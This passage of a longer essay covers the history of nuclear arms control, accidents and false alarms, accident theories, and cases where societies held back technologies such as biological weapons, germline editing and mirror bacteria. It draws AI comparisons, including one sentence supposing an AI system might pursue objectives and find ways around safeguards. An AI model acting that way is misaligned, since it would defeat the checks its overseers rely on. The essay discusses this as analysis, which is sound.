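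Test bans also worked only partly. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. Countries began signing a complete ban in 1996, and although it has never come into force, only North Korea announced a nuclear explosion between 1999 and 2025.

### Why nobody has used one since 1945

Scholars disagree about why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Kenneth Waltz credited deterrence, arguing that a government that expects nuclear retaliation will not strike first. He even thought that a slow spread of the weapons might make the world safer. Deterrence explains why the superpowers never attacked each other, but it explains less well why the United States did not use the bomb in Vietnam against an enemy that had no nuclear weapons.

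Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders increasingly saw nuclear weapons as something a decent country does not use. She found officials who ruled them out on moral grounds, or because they expected the world to be horrified, even when generals thought the weapons might help. Her evidence is good for some officials but weaker for the public. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60% of Americans approved of an imaginary nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to avoid losing 20,000 American soldiers. John Mueller doubts that the bomb made much difference, since by 1945 the major powers already wanted to avoid another world war.

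These explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from a single history how much each contributed. Luck is another possible explanation, given the accidents and false alarms. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would have had a 44% chance of avoiding one for the 81 years since 1945. At 3% a year, the chance would have been about 8%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against a very high risk, but it does not show that the risk was small enough to live with for centuries.

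### After New START

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Exchange Monitor. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August if it existed. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, from October, the two governments have no treaty limits, no unwritten understandings and no talks about new ones for the first time since the 1970s. Kristensen and Korda note that analysts have also lost the official figures the treaty provided.

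Russia had offered to keep to the old limits for another year. The United States was not interested, Kommersant reports, because it did not want to limit its own forces while China's were growing. It wants China in any new agreement. China refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller, and Russia wants British and French weapons to count, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. France plans to enlarge its arsenal.

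The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no timetable and no plans for arms control talks. Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. His call is a little like Gromyko's position in 1946, since it is easier to support abolition than to accept a limit next year.

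### Did governments lose control too?

The scientists lost control of the weapon, if they ever had it. In 1939, Szilard and a few colleagues could still decide whom to tell about their work. Once the work needed government money, they could only advise, and governments ignored most of their advice on the largest decisions.

Governments have done better, but unevenly. The United States kept the bomb from the Soviet Union for only about four years. The superpowers later tried to stop other countries from getting it and mostly succeeded, and so far everyone has avoided nuclear war. These successes count as control, although nobody knows how reliably governments can keep avoiding war. No government can get rid of the weapons or decide alone how many there will be. Governments lost much of their control over the technology's course in the late 1940s. They regained some of it from the 1960s by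 acting together, but since February they have been giving up part of what they regained.

The nuclear case is therefore evidence that people can slow or partly reverse a dangerous technology in a world of rival states, though it cannot show how often they succeed.

Some of this history applies to AI. Like the bomb project, several AI companies were started by people who feared what someone else would build. Governments again see a race and want the technology's benefits as well as protection from it, so an outright ban has little appeal. Negotiators of any AI treaty would probably argue again over who must reveal or give up something first.

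AI lacks most of the features that made nuclear weapons easier to restrain. Zaidi and Dafoe list several. States owned nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies build most AI and sell it throughout the economy. Extra warheads add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Like enriched uranium, the advanced chips in large data centres are scarce, and governments can count and restrict them. But anyone with a copy of a finished model can duplicate it, which is impossible with uranium. The nuclear taboo also depends on a clear line between using a bomb and not using it, whereas people already use AI every day.

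A bomb also does not pursue objectives or find ways around a safeguard, though it can go off by accident. The physicists knew quite precisely what their device would do and lost control only over how people used it, so their experience is no guide to whether an AI system will do what its developers trained it to do.

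## Accidents and false alarms with nuclear weapons

Governments want nuclear weapons to always work when ordered and never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that helps meet one demand often makes the other harder to meet.

Suppose a bomb explodes only if two switches both close. Each switch has a one in a thousand chance of closing by mistake in a crash, and the same chance of staying open when the crew wants the bomb to explode. If the switches fail independently, a crash sets off the bomb one time in a million, but the bomb also fails to explode on about one order in 500, twice as often as with a single switch. If either switch were enough to set off the bomb, it would explode in about one crash in 500 and fail on one order in a million. Designers can make both errors rarer than with a single switch by using three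 switches, any two of which are enough. Each error then happens about three times in a million. This works only if one event cannot make several switches fail together.

Locks present the same problem. A permissive action link keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe. They stop a thief or a rogue officer, but also a loyal crew that cannot get the code because an attack has cut communications. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, had set the launch code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denies this.

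A government can also delegate the authority to launch. President Eisenhower allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. An enemy could no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president, but more people had the power to start a nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes a Soviet system called Perimeter. If nuclear explosions had occurred and the leaders were out of contact, a few officers in a bunker could use it to send launch orders to the country's missiles.

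Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. It saves the missiles from destruction but leaves only minutes to check whether the warning is true. In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, argued against it in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019). He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

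### Bombs in crashed aircraft

Early American bombs were fairly easy to keep safe because crews stored the nuclear material apart from the explosives. In the late 1950s the military began to deploy bombs with the nuclear material sealed inside, ready for use at any moment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion "negligible", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). But a 1959 study at Sandia, a laboratory that helps design the weapons, said that weapons ready for use could not be absolutely safe and that safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". It also warned that someone might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

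In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs on board, each more than 200 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The bombs were supposed to explode only if the crew armed them and dropped them on purpose, and the crew had left both on "safe". But the breakup pulled out safety pins and began the arming sequence in both bombs. One floated down on its parachute, and only its arm/safe switch prevented an explosion. The other fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts.

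Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe (Connecticut Public, 2013). His reading seems better than the optimistic view that the switch did what its designers intended, because the same type of switch had failed in other incidents. The crash had also disrupted several safeguards at once, so nobody could calculate the risk by multiplying their separate chances of failure.

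Cords attached to the aircraft had pulled out the safety pins. Two years earlier General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had proposed replacing these cords with something more convenient for his crews. In this case, a change meant to improve readiness might also have made the bombs safer.

In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base at Thule, Greenland. As a precaution, Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 in the air near the missile warning radar there, so that if headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. A fire on board forced the crew to bail out, and one man died. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion, because designers had arranged the explosives so that an accidental blast starting at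 one point would not set off the nuclear material.

A BBC report later suggested that a whole bomb was missing. The Danish scholar Svend Aage Christensen argues that only a uranium part from one bomb was missing, and the National Security Archive finds his case convincing. The United States ended its routine flights with nuclear weapons after the crash.

### The submarine B-59

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, according to the National Security Archive (2012). The US Navy did not know about these torpedoes. It planned to drop small explosive charges to signal submarines to surface, and the State Department sent Moscow a description of the procedure. The captains later said they had never received it.

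On 27 October American ships and aircraft found one of the submarines, B-59, and forced it to surface. There are several versions of what happened next to its captain, Valentin Savitsky:

- Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on board, said that Savitsky lost his temper while still underwater and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's recollection, printed in Mozgovoi (2002), in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, Savitsky calmed down after consulting two officers and decided to surface. One of them was Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff.
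- Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, placed the danger after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and guns firing, and Savitsky thought war had begun. He ordered a dive and called for the torpedo, but a signalman was blocking the stairs. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back.
- In the popular version, which Nautilus repeats, two senior officers wanted to fire and Arkhipov vetoed it.

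The National Security Archive (2022) points out that neither Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account, in 1997, he left out his own role and any order to use the nuclear torpedo. He said that the captain might have dived by instinct and then believed he was under attack. The National Interest's *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis* adds that the warhead needed some preparation, so even a serious order might not have led to a launch. It is reasonably clear that one captain, out of touch with Moscow, could have fired a nuclear weapon, but much less certain how close he came to doing so.

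### False warnings of attack

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) was responsible for warning the United States and Canada of missile attacks. On 9 November 1979, its computers falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's command plane for nuclear war, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellites had not confirmed any missiles.

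According to the National Security Archive, software for simulating an attack somehow got onto the live displays during a test, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. The usual explanation for the false alarm, however, is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake.

Sources also disagree about the date of the best-known story about these alarms. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told a colleague that Odom had woken him at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive places the calls in November, but the journalist Eric Schlosser, in *Command and Control* (2013), dates them to June 1980. June fits the hour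 better, since Schlosser says the November alarm came at about eleven in the morning.

In June 1980 a NORAD computer began putting errors into routine messages. They should have shown "000" missiles launched, but some of the zeros turned into twos. Bomber crews started their engines, then stood down when the radars and satellites showed nothing unusual. It happened again three days later. NORAD blamed a 46-cent computer chip, but Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told President Carter that engineers could not make the chip fail again in tests. He expected other false alerts, but said in a memorandum quoted by Time that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken".

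There is some support for Brown's confidence. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, a memorandum to Carter, Brzezinski (1978) counted seven false alarms since 1960 and said NORAD's commander had reported no confidence in any of the warnings. An article in Warrior Maven cites a 1980 Senate report that found the military had never called a Missile Attack Conference, the highest level of alarm. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attributed the system's shortcomings to poor management and inadequate computers. GAO later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". All these judgements could be right, because the checks worked, but they did so in peacetime, when officers had little reason to believe an attack had begun.

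On 26 September 1983, a tense time in the Cold War, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass on warnings of real attacks. He reported a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles and because ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight on high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket flames.

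It is disputed whether the world's survival depended on Petrov's guess. Russian officials said in 2006 that no one person could have started a nuclear war, because their commanders required confirmation from several systems. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were that autumn. *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (The World, 2015) quotes an American intelligence review which concluded that relations may have been "on a hair trigger". *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) argues that there was no war scare.

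### Are such accidents normal?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents from time to time, however good their operators are. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Such systems, which include nuclear power stations, have both interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot immediately understand, and tight coupling, meaning that failures spread too fast for anyone to stop them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so most classes go on if one lecturer is ill. An assembly line is tightly coupled but not complex, because everyone can see how one stage affects the next.

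Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, because they add parts that can interact. Perrow also thought that managers face a contradiction when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity means people on the spot need freedom to deal with surprises, but tight coupling means they need to follow a drill.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company, and found that some organisations do very dangerous work with remarkably few serious failures. They credited constant training, backup equipment and people, a habit of learning from small errors, and leaders who put safety first. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Their approach became known as high-reliability theory.

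The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear forces because they looked like a good case for high reliability. They had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and there had been no accidental war. If Perrow was right, there should still have been dangerous failures caused by complexity and tight coupling. Sagan looked for them in declassified documents and interviews.

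One of many false alarms with nuclear weapons happened at night during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at several air bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had heard that there would be no drills, so they had reason to think the alarm was real. An officer drove towards the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

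Sagan thought Thule showed how a safeguard can add a new danger. The B-52 had been sent to watch the base's radar. If one of its bombs had exploded near the base, it could have destroyed both the radar and the aircraft, and headquarters might have taken the silence for a Soviet attack. He also argued that military organisations learned less than they should have, because officers had reasons to hide errors or blame individuals. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better, although the high-reliability theorists had identified some useful practices.

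La Porte replied that the theories were not really rivals. The Berkeley group had described how some organisations succeed and had never claimed that any of them always would. Near misses are also ambiguous, since the fighters at Volk Field nearly took off, but somebody stopped them. A search for failures does not show how often the same procedures worked. There is evidence that NORAD learned, since it launched ten fighters in November 1979 and none in June 1980. But a later GAO review found that the system kept reporting false events after NORAD had tried to fix it.

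Both theories may also place the causes of accidents too late in a weapon's life. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that many military accidents begin when officials buy software. If soldiers first try a system when it is almost finished, engineers can no longer correct its basic design. Collingridge made a similar complaint about technologies in general. Ding's argument suggests involving operators earlier, a remedy that Perrow's theory does not suggest. A 2020 report for the Institute for Security and Technology recommends simpler technology for the most important nuclear systems, but says the US military is unlikely to accept this because it keeps adding complexity.

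### What eighty-one years without nuclear war can show

If a nuclear war had the same chance, *p*, of starting each year, independently of other years, the chance of 81 years without one would be (1 − *p*)^81. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.6%, so the record since 1945 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any constant yearly risk from zero to about 3.6%.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
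|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

The risk has surely not been constant. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If it was one in three in 1962 and 0.5% in every other year, the chance of avoiding war until now was about 45%, almost the same as with a steady 1%. But the chance of war in the next century would be 39% instead of 63%, provided there was no similar crisis. The risk in one year also depends on what happened in earlier years. The missile crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev into setting up a hotline, which may have made later years safer.

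The calculation also has a survivorship problem, because nobody can look back on a war that killed everyone who might have studied it. Suppose the yearly risk was 3.6% and half of all nuclear wars would leave no one able to do this calculation. Out of 1,000 such histories, about 50 would have no war, 475 would have a war with people left to study it, and 475 would have no one left. Peace would then have lasted in nearly 10% of the 525 histories that someone could study, compared with 5% of all the histories. This would make the long peace weaker evidence of safety, and it would be no evidence at all if every nuclear war killed everyone. Philosophers disagree about whether to leave out the histories without observers, but most plausible nuclear wars would leave many survivors, so the correction is probably modest.

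Officials have sometimes mistaken a lack of accidental explosions for evidence that weapons are safe. In the mid-1970s, reviewers at Sandia found that they could not calculate how unsafe some weapons would be in a fire or crash. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided that further studies and gradual improvements were enough because no accidental explosion had happened yet, a decision that disturbed the experts at Sandia.

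Another method is to break the path to war into steps and estimate how likely each one is, as engineers do for nuclear reactor accidents. If a serious crisis came every 20 years on average and one in ten led to war, the yearly risk would be 0.5%. History gives some evidence for the first number, but the second is mostly guesswork. Martin Hellman recommends this method in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, ed., 2021), but acknowledges that it is harder to apply to wars than to reactors, because a pump either works or fails, whereas crises vary continuously in severity.

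Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist in Paris, thinks scholars and officials overstate the role of control in avoiding nuclear explosions. He calls it luck when people avoided an explosion without being in control, or after their controls had failed. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) argues that overconfidence that nuclear weapons can be controlled is dangerous, because people who believe they managed past crises well will take more risks in the next one. He studies France, where he finds this overconfidence especially strong.

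Luck and control can be hard to separate. Petrov's superiors had put him in the bunker to judge whether warnings were real, so they deserve some credit for his good judgement. But he later said that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers used to obeying orders, might have reported an attack. If so, it was lucky that he was on duty. The blocked stairs on B-59, if Ketov was right about them, were clearly luck. Pelopidas's argument is strongest for cases like this. It does not show that luck explains most of the 81 years, since for nearly all of that time no one was close to firing.

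### Technology roulette

In *Technology Roulette*, Richard Danzig (2018), a former US secretary of the navy, applied the lessons of nuclear weapons, aviation and computing to AI and synthetic biology. He argued that military superiority is not the same as security, because a stronger force may deter attacks but cannot deter accidents. Rivals also usually copy a new technology soon after its invention, and some will be less careful with it. Danzig therefore expected the pursuit of superiority to increase accidents, and predicted that the American national security establishment would "lose control of what it creates" a number of times. He admitted that nobody could reliably estimate the risk.

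This prediction is mainly about losing control of devices. Some of the accidents might cause little harm, and would count only as deviations on the scale used by Stix and colleagues. But Danzig feared worse from technologies that can spread. In Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), he makes the same point as Zaidi and Dafoe about copying AI, and adds that a bomb cannot change the code that controls it. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory in one country can likewise threaten every other country.

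Militaries often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person makes the final decision to use force. Danzig thinks this safeguard has "little and declining benefit". People did catch the nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, but they had several minutes and, more importantly, other sensors to compare with the faulty report. An operator whose only information comes from the machine can't make that comparison.

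During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a computer in the American Patriot air defence system mistook a British jet for a hostile missile. The crew did not override it in time, and both airmen died. Commanders then took the Patriots off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order, switched automatic mode back on and shot down an American jet, killing the pilot. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) counts 11 Patriot engagements by American units in that campaign, two of them against friendly aircraft. According to Breaking Defense, John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that such a system is in effect fully automated if its crew is poorly trained.

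Training can only partly prevent automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes as a tendency to rely too much on automated systems, even when other information contradicts them. Supervisors would probably do better with a separate source of information, enough time to use it, and permission to disagree with the machine. These safeguards carry risks in battle. A Patriot crew faces its own version of the always/never dilemma, because if it waits too long it may let a real missile through.

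Danzig recommends designing systems so that people can limit the damage when the systems fail, and preparing to recover. He also wants countries to help their opponents avoid accidents through shared reporting systems and common emergency plans. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in a secret 1976 agreement that updated their arrangements for urgent messages about nuclear incidents (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

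In July 2025 Danzig told Schneider, in *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, that the US Department of Defense was adopting AI too slowly. Like Toner, he wanted defenders to use AI to fix flaws in their software before attackers could exploit them. But in 2018 he had warned, much as Collingridge did, against waiting to control a technology until people depend on it. A military that follows both pieces of advice will have to adopt AI quickly for defence and still do the slow work of designing it to fail safely.

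## Technologies that were held back or corrected late

Arguments about controlling technology often rest on either the pessimistic claim that people always end up building and spreading a technology that is useful enough, or the optimistic claim that societies notice harm and correct course in time. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could build them, which is evidence against the pessimistic claim, but testing either claim requires looking at more than one technology.

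### Two collections of restraint

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology that had looked promising. He has about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more study. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) mentions radioactive "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, and a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller wanted to build. It also counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which they gave up.

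Some of the technologies on this list were not deliberately refused. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas says early electric cars lost out because buyers found petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. The United States gave up Project Westford, a belt of copper needles in orbit for relaying radio signals, only after it had launched the needles and communications satellites had made them unnecessary. The list is a good source of cases to investigate, but nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

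AI Impacts, a research group, uses a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harm to other people. The staff find cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that they have investigated and eleven more that they find plausible. The three are:

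- geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, which might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century;
- nuclear power in countries that rejected it, worth $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year;
- vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose, which might have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the covid pandemic.

It is less clear that anyone turned down a gain of their own. An earlier covid vaccine would have been worth trillions of dollars to the world, but its maker would have received only a small share. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt the cases, and does not establish whether the incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

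The same study explains more convincingly how restraint works. Countries that stopped building reactors also stopped learning how to build them cheaply, so nuclear power stayed expensive, which made it easier to oppose. This is Hughes's technological momentum in reverse. Norms among scientists can also be strong, but they can collapse. Climate researchers avoided geoengineering for decades, until a prominent scientist published on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on geoengineering had grown more than twentyfold.

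### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to build biological weapons, although large tests over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that they would work. His advisers argued that the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. People often explain the decision by saying that the weapons were useless because germs are slow and unpredictable. Maas thinks it is a common mistake to assume, once a government has dropped a weapon, that the weapon could never have worked.

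The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and within two years had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that secretly worked on these weapons. Soviet biologists had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce better ones. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's size only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

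The Soviet Union could hide all this for so long because the treaty provided for no inspectors. Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the treaty now has 189 member countries and still no independent body to check on them. Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose honest companies' secrets.

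The ban therefore failed to restrain one of the two countries that mattered most. But most governments never started a biological weapons programme, and historians know of no large-scale use of these weapons in war since Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War.

### Scientists who stopped, and one who did not

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. Researchers largely complied. The following February about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the risk. Some experiments would need sealed laboratories, or bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

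The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules in 1976. ORF Middle East also credits the meeting with influencing the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide. As experiments went on without causing harm, NIH began to relax the rules in 1979. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

The pause in recombinant DNA research may be the clearest success for adaptive response, because scientists stopped before anything had gone wrong, learned more, and then loosened the rules. It helped that only a few laboratories could do the work, most needed government grants, and no company had a product to lose. The pause also lasted only seven months. By 1977 competition was already causing trouble. A California team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results.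 The organisers of the Asilomar conference had also kept weapons off the agenda while Soviet laboratories were taking up the same methods.

Human germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use it to produce children until it was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics already had a simple way to protect the children of such men, and the edits did not match the natural mutation that He was trying to copy. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none raised the alarm publicly. A third child was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

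Almost everyone else kept to the norm. By 2020 about 70 countries prohibited such births, China then made them a crime, and nobody confirmed another in the next few years. The norm has since come under commercial pressure, and in 2025 an American start-up raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe. A norm like this can work despite a few defectors only because each can do limited harm. He put three children at risk, but a scientist who released a self-spreading organism could put everyone at risk.

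### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria would be made of molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Immune systems, predators and most antibiotics depend on the shape of bacteria's molecules, so mirror bacteria might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they are safe. Several of these scientists had once hoped to build mirror life themselves, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore in The Straits Times.

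Researchers gave up little of practical value by not pursuing mirror life. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), it offers few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, including drugs, without it. BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be working on mirror organisms, although the European Union, the United States and China have funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Experts quoted there expect that creating a mirror organism would take another 10 to 30 years.

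The call has won wide support but led to few legal restrictions, and no binding global ban exists. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) reports that the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly declared that mirror organisms should never exist. In the same month the US government stopped funding dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives organisms more harmful abilities, and ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) includes mirror organisms in a footnote. But the policy does not ban privately funded work, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in such rules.

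Scientists also disagree about where to stop. Some would ban building a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, but the steps towards one also help with new drugs. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled non-living parts into an ordinary, non-mirror cell that copied its own genome, grew, and divided for a few generations. Making a mirror cell would require many of the same skills.

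Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that correcting course would not work for mirror life, because there are few reliable early warning signs and containment may become impossible with the first successful experiment. If they are right, mirror bacteria would be one of Bostrom's black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, and the call not to create them is the earliest serious attempt to hold back such a technology. Restraint will not really be tested until someone is able to build them.

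### Does containment always fail?

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, is much more pessimistic. His book *The Coming Wave* begins with a chapter called "Containment Is Not Possible", though he later argues that people must find a way. An extract from the book, *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (Suleyman, 2023), defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, close down a technology at any stage. He thinks inventors quickly lose control of what happens to their inventions.

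Some of Suleyman's examples are weaker than they look. He says Thomas Edison was horrified when people used the phonograph for music, but the list of uses Edison published in 1878 included music. He says Alfred Nobel meant his explosives only for mining and railways, but Nobel also invented a smokeless powder for guns and sold it to the Italian government. Suleyman is right that Henry Ford could not have stopped a car accident, but other people did a lot to make driving safer, and the American death rate per mile driven has fallen by more than 90% since the early 1920s.

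The book also cites rulers and guilds who tried to block new machines. The crossbow supports its argument, since a church council condemned the weapon's use against Christians in 1139 and armies ignored the ruling. The knitting machine does too, because English workshops adopted it even though Elizabeth I refused to patent it. Ottoman printing is a more doubtful example. A press for Turkish books opened only in the 1720s, although Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the early 1500s, but the historian Kathryn Schwartz has found little good evidence that the sultans ever banned printing. Japan's long isolation counts as a failure of containment only if containment has to be permanent.

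Suleyman treats nuclear weapons as a partial exception. CFCs are another, because governments closed the industry down. He cites these refrigerator gases for the damage they did to the ozone layer. A narrower version of his claim holds up better. No state has permanently kept out a technology that was cheap, easy to copy and useful in most parts of the economy, such as electricity or the computer. That matters for AI, which is also useful across most of the economy.

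### Early warnings and late action

*Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, two volumes of case studies that the European Environment Agency published in 2001 and 2013, provides evidence against the optimists' claim. Most of its cases are products that people kept using for decades after someone noticed the harm. In 1898, for instance, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked jagged under a microscope. Britain introduced its first asbestos rules in 1931, but they covered only part of the industry, and officials had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

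| Product | First credible warning | First partial limits | Ban on nearly all use | Years from warning to ban | Worldwide end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1931 | 1999 | 101 | none yet |
| Leaded petrol (United States) | 1925 | 1973 | 1996 | 71 | 2021 |
| CFCs (industrialised countries) | 1974 | 1978 | 1996 | 22 | 2010 |

The dates involve some judgement. American limits had removed more than 90% of the lead from petrol by 1986, so one could also say that effective action took 61 years. The table makes Britain's record on asbestos look better than it is, because the cancer asbestos causes can take forty years to appear and still kills more than 2,000 people there a year.

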